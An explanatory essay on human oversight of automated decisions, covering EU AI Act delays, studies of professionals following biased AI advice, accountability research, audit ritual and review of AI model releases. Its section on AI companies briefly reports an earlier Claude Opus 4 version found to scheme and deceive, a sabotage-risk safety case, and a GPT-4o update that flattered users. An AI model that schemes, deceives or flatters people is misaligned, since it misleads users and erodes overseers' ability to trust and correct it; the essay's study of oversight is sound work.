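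None of these duties applies yet. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and access to public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most of these rules were originally due to apply in August 2026. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the changes partly to delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. It did not change the wording of Article 14.

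Two other changes in the amending law affect reviewers. The law no longer requires employers to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, only to take measures to support that knowledge. It also widens the circumstances in which organisations that use AI may process sensitive personal data to detect bias, where this is strictly necessary. That could help an office find out whether its reviewers treat groups unequally.

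Before the European Union adopted the delay, Soares (2026) warned in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that it could leave some sensitive systems permanently outside the rules, because the law isn't retroactive. A provider may therefore benefit from putting its system on the market before the new date.

### How oversight can legitimise a flawed system

The best-known argument against such rules comes from Green (2021), who surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make it easier to adopt faulty algorithms.

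Suppose critics point out that the housing office's system miscounts back pay. The office replies that a person checks every refusal, which weakens the objection, and the city buys the system. When the cleaner loses her rent support, the office and the software company can blame the reviewer who signed, even though the reviewer had three minutes and no training in the rule. If the office hadn't promised a human check, the city might have demanded a better system or done without one.

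Encouraging reviewers to overrule the system more often wouldn't solve this problem, because they may overrule the wrong answers. Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges, who saw risk scores when setting bail, were more likely to depart from a lenient recommendation for a Black defendant than for a white defendant with a similar score.

One reply to Green is that oversight sometimes works. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites people who took over from self-driving cars in time and child welfare experts who corrected bad algorithmic advice. A 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues provides good evidence for this. A technical fault caused software at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to display some wrong risk scores. Staff followed the wrong scores less often than the right ones, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's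 approval. They could consult other information about the family, which many reviewers can't do.

The same magazine article reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even over several rounds and with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article concludes that the law should require tests of oversight. Walter (2023) likewise argues that nobody should rely on oversight in a use where tests show that it fails to prevent harm or increases it.

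Green would go further and require an agency to first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. This puts responsibility on the institution that chose the system, but the review could become a formality too if the agency writes the evidence and nobody else can check it.

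Even a human reviewer who corrects few mistakes may be worth keeping, because a claimant may want someone who can listen and give reasons. This is a fair reason to have a person in the office, but it doesn't justify telling the city that the person makes the system safe. Green's argument is strongest against that claim of safety, and the evidence from Allegheny County counters the argument only for reviewers who have independent information.

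### Professionals who could overrule a biased AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI system that discriminates. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up sets of numbers for five minutes. They also received a loan of 100 points, which tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back.

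The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" AI used each applicant's gender, nationality, age, education, income and interview score. It favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. A "fair" AI ignored gender and nationality.

Finally, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair one and a third the generic one. The researchers told people who had the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They paid participants according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, give these average results:

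| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid by applicants the bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid by applicants the AI recommended | | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Correct sums by applicants the HR staff chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Correct sums by applicants the AI recommended | | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance, and having an AI didn't improve their choices. Even when the AI rated one applicant far above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. They followed the fair and the generic AI equally often, and rated the two as equally fair.

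The AI's advantage in the table may be too large, because the researchers had no separate group of applicants to test the models on. But this doesn't affect the comparison of how the fair and generic AIs influenced people.

The AI had a weak but real influence on participants' choices. Without AI, participants slightly favoured women, choosing the woman about 54 per cent of the time when a man and a woman were otherwise alike. This preference disappeared with the fair AI. With the generic AI, it became a bias against women, according to the conference paper and the full report's summary, but in the report's detailed results this reversal appears only among male participants. The generic AI also made people less likely to choose Italians, while the fair AI left German participants' bias against Italians unchanged.

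Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed an aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. Participants often overruled the AI, yet their decisions still moved towards its biases. Their own preferences mattered about as much with an AI as without one, so the AI's bias could add to theirs. They made their choices for small sums of money and knew only six facts about each applicant, which limits how far the results apply to real hiring.

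In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, 528 people screened job candidates with recommendations from a simulated AI. People chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or one without racial preferences. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90 per cent of the time. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made people 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes about the job.

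The Joint Research Centre's participants had stated their preferences beforehand and knew how the AI worked, which may have made the AI easier to ignore. But the experiments differ in too many ways to say why one group followed the AI so much more. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies have compared the fairness of human, AI and AI-assisted hiring decisions. On the evidence so far, giving people the power to overrule a biased system doesn't remove its bias, whether they overrule it often or hardly ever.

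### Answering to someone for the decision

An office could try to improve its reviewers' judgment by making them justify their decisions. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on this in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that whether it helps depends on whom people answer to, when they learn they will have to justify themselves, and what they have to explain.

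Accountability is most likely to make people think carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain their decision. It works best when the person they answer to is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and wants an accurate decision, and when they don't know that person's views. It also helps if that person cares about how they reached the decision, not only about the outcome.

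People who know the views of the person they must answer to tend to adopt those views. People who learn only after committing to a decision that they must explain it tend to look for reasons why they were right. A reviewer who signs a refusal and has to defend it months later, when the cleaner appeals, is in the second situation.

In the Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews, the 13 professionals saw it as their role to represent their employer's perspective and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that professionals often put the company's interests before fairness. Someone who knows what their manager wants can use the AI's recommendation to support it.

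Accountability can reduce automation bias. In a simulated flight task run by Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000), people made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But being held accountable, like being paid, doesn't help reviewers apply a rule they don't know. Lerner and Tetlock also describe experiments in which accountable people gave more weight to irrelevant information, apparently because they tried to use all the information they had.

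Gaudeul and colleagues recommend giving users a way to justify their overrides. But if only overrides need justification, agreement becomes the easier choice. The housing office could instead tell reviewers in advance that an experienced colleague from another team will ask about a random sample of their decisions, including those where they agreed with the system.

### How checking becomes ceremony

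Power's work on auditing explains how an organisation can check more and more without learning whether its decisions are any good. Direct checks are often expensive and require expert judgment, so auditors examine the organisation's own system of controls. The organisation then has a reason to produce records that are easy to audit.

At the housing office, recalculating a cleaner's income takes half an hour. An auditor can much more quickly confirm that every file has a signature, every reviewer has a training certificate and the software recorded each login. Managers will soon make sure that all three are in order, and the auditor will then report full compliance even though nobody has recalculated any incomes.

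Power also describes how failures tend to lead to demands for more auditing, because few people want to conclude that auditing can't provide the assurance they expect. After a scandal over wrong refusals, the office might add a second signature. If the second reviewer has the same three minutes and the same training, the extra signature will lengthen the record but lead to very few additional corrections.

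This account explains how ritual oversight can arise, but doesn't establish how common it is. Records can also be useful, because without a log nobody could discover that a reviewer had approved 100 refusals in ten minutes. The matrices used in the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses similarly give a supervisor a record to check, even though many analysts skip the method's central rule.

### Review inside and around AI companies

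AI companies have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Some write a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable, and assign a team to challenge it. Anthropic did this for a 2025 report in which it argued that the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4 was very low.

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments, reviewed the report. So did METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Both broadly accepted the conclusion but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. Unlike a devil's advocate, these reviewers were free to agree, so their agreement is some evidence for the conclusion. But Anthropic released the model in May and published the report in October, so the reviews couldn't have stopped the release.

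According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the outside safety lab Apollo Research found that an earlier version of the model readily schemed and deceived, and advised against releasing it either inside or outside the company. Anthropic released a later version after more training. This is the clearest of these cases in which a review coincided with a change in what the public received. The review may not have caused the change, because Anthropic had noticed similar problems itself.

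OpenAI recorded the effect of outside advice more precisely when it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Because anyone could download and modify these models, OpenAI had tested how dangerous someone could make them through further training. METR and other outside experts reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. The changes included new analyses and clearer reporting.

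Outside reviewers may also depend on the company for access. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave it confidential information, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's public report. METR disclosed this condition, so readers can take it into account, but a reviewer who needs the company's approval to publish is not fully independent.

In another case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because measurements and trials with users looked good, and the testers lacked the authority to stop the release. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later wrote that the launch had been the wrong decision and promised to let concerns like the testers' block future releases.

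These are a few published cases from 2025, and companies choose much of what they publish. In these cases, reviews changed analyses and perhaps a model, but no reviewer alone cancelled a release. A company may also drop a risky plan because it expects a review to go badly, and outsiders would never see that.

Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced AI models to have annual independent audits from 2028. Whether these audits improve decisions will depend on what the auditors can see and test. If they check only that a company followed its own written procedure, a company with a weak procedure will pass. Power's account suggests that companies would then focus on producing documents that satisfy the auditor.

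### Measuring ritual oversight

An office can test whether its final review changes anything. The simplest measure is the *override rate*, the share of the system's answers that a reviewer changes. Suppose three reviewers each receive 200 answers, 40 of them faulty, and every override reverses a yes-or-no decision:

| | Signs everything | Overrules at random | Overrules well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 0 | 20 | 20 |
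| Faulty answers corrected | 0 | 4 | 18 |
| Right answers overturned | 0 | 16 | 2 |
| Right decisions at the end | 160 | 148 | 176 |

Ritual oversight, in which the reviewer signs off on every result, adds nothing. A reviewer who overrules at random makes results worse but can have the same override rate as one who overrules well, so the rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer helps. In the Joint Research Centre's study, participants overruled the AI very often but did not choose better applicants.

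A rejection rate of zero is a warning sign only if the system makes enough mistakes. If a system is wrong 1 per cent of the time, there is a 37 per cent chance that 100 claims contain no mistakes. But if an independent check finds that a fifth of the answers are faulty, a reviewer who has approved 200 in a row is almost certainly not reviewing them.

*Planted errors* are more informative. The office inserts answers it knows to be wrong, counts how many the reviewer catches, and removes the rest before they affect anyone. Airports similarly insert images of fictional weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. Twenty planted errors are enough to expose a very poor check, because even a reviewer who normally catches 14 per cent of errors would miss all 20 only about one time in 20. Distinguishing a reviewer who catches half from one who catches 60 per cent takes far more. The office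 should also insert invented answers it knows to be right, so that it can calculate the false alarm rate.

The errors planted to test reviewers have to resemble real ones. Beck and colleagues' participants missed most of the figures that broke a rule, but they would have looked like excellent reviewers on a test full of typing mistakes.

Planting many errors can also distort the result. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. A reviewer who meets a planted error every few claims may therefore stay more alert than one who meets a real error once a week. The office should spread the tests over months.

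The measure closest to the purpose of the role is the number of decisions the reviewer changes for the better. To estimate it, the office saves the decision that would have gone out without the review, then asks someone who knows neither that decision nor the reviewer's to decide a random sample of the claims afresh. The sample should include decisions the reviewer approved as well as those the reviewer overrode, because any mistakes the reviewer missed will be among the approvals. Counting the decisions the reviewer corrected and those the reviewer made wrong, separately for each group of claimants, would show whether the reviewer helps people with local payslips at the expense of people with foreign ones.

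An AI company makes too few major releases to calculate such rates. But it can write down before a review starts which findings would delay the release, and afterwards publish each recommendation and what it did in response. Outsiders could then see whether the company delayed the release when a reviewer reported one of those findings.
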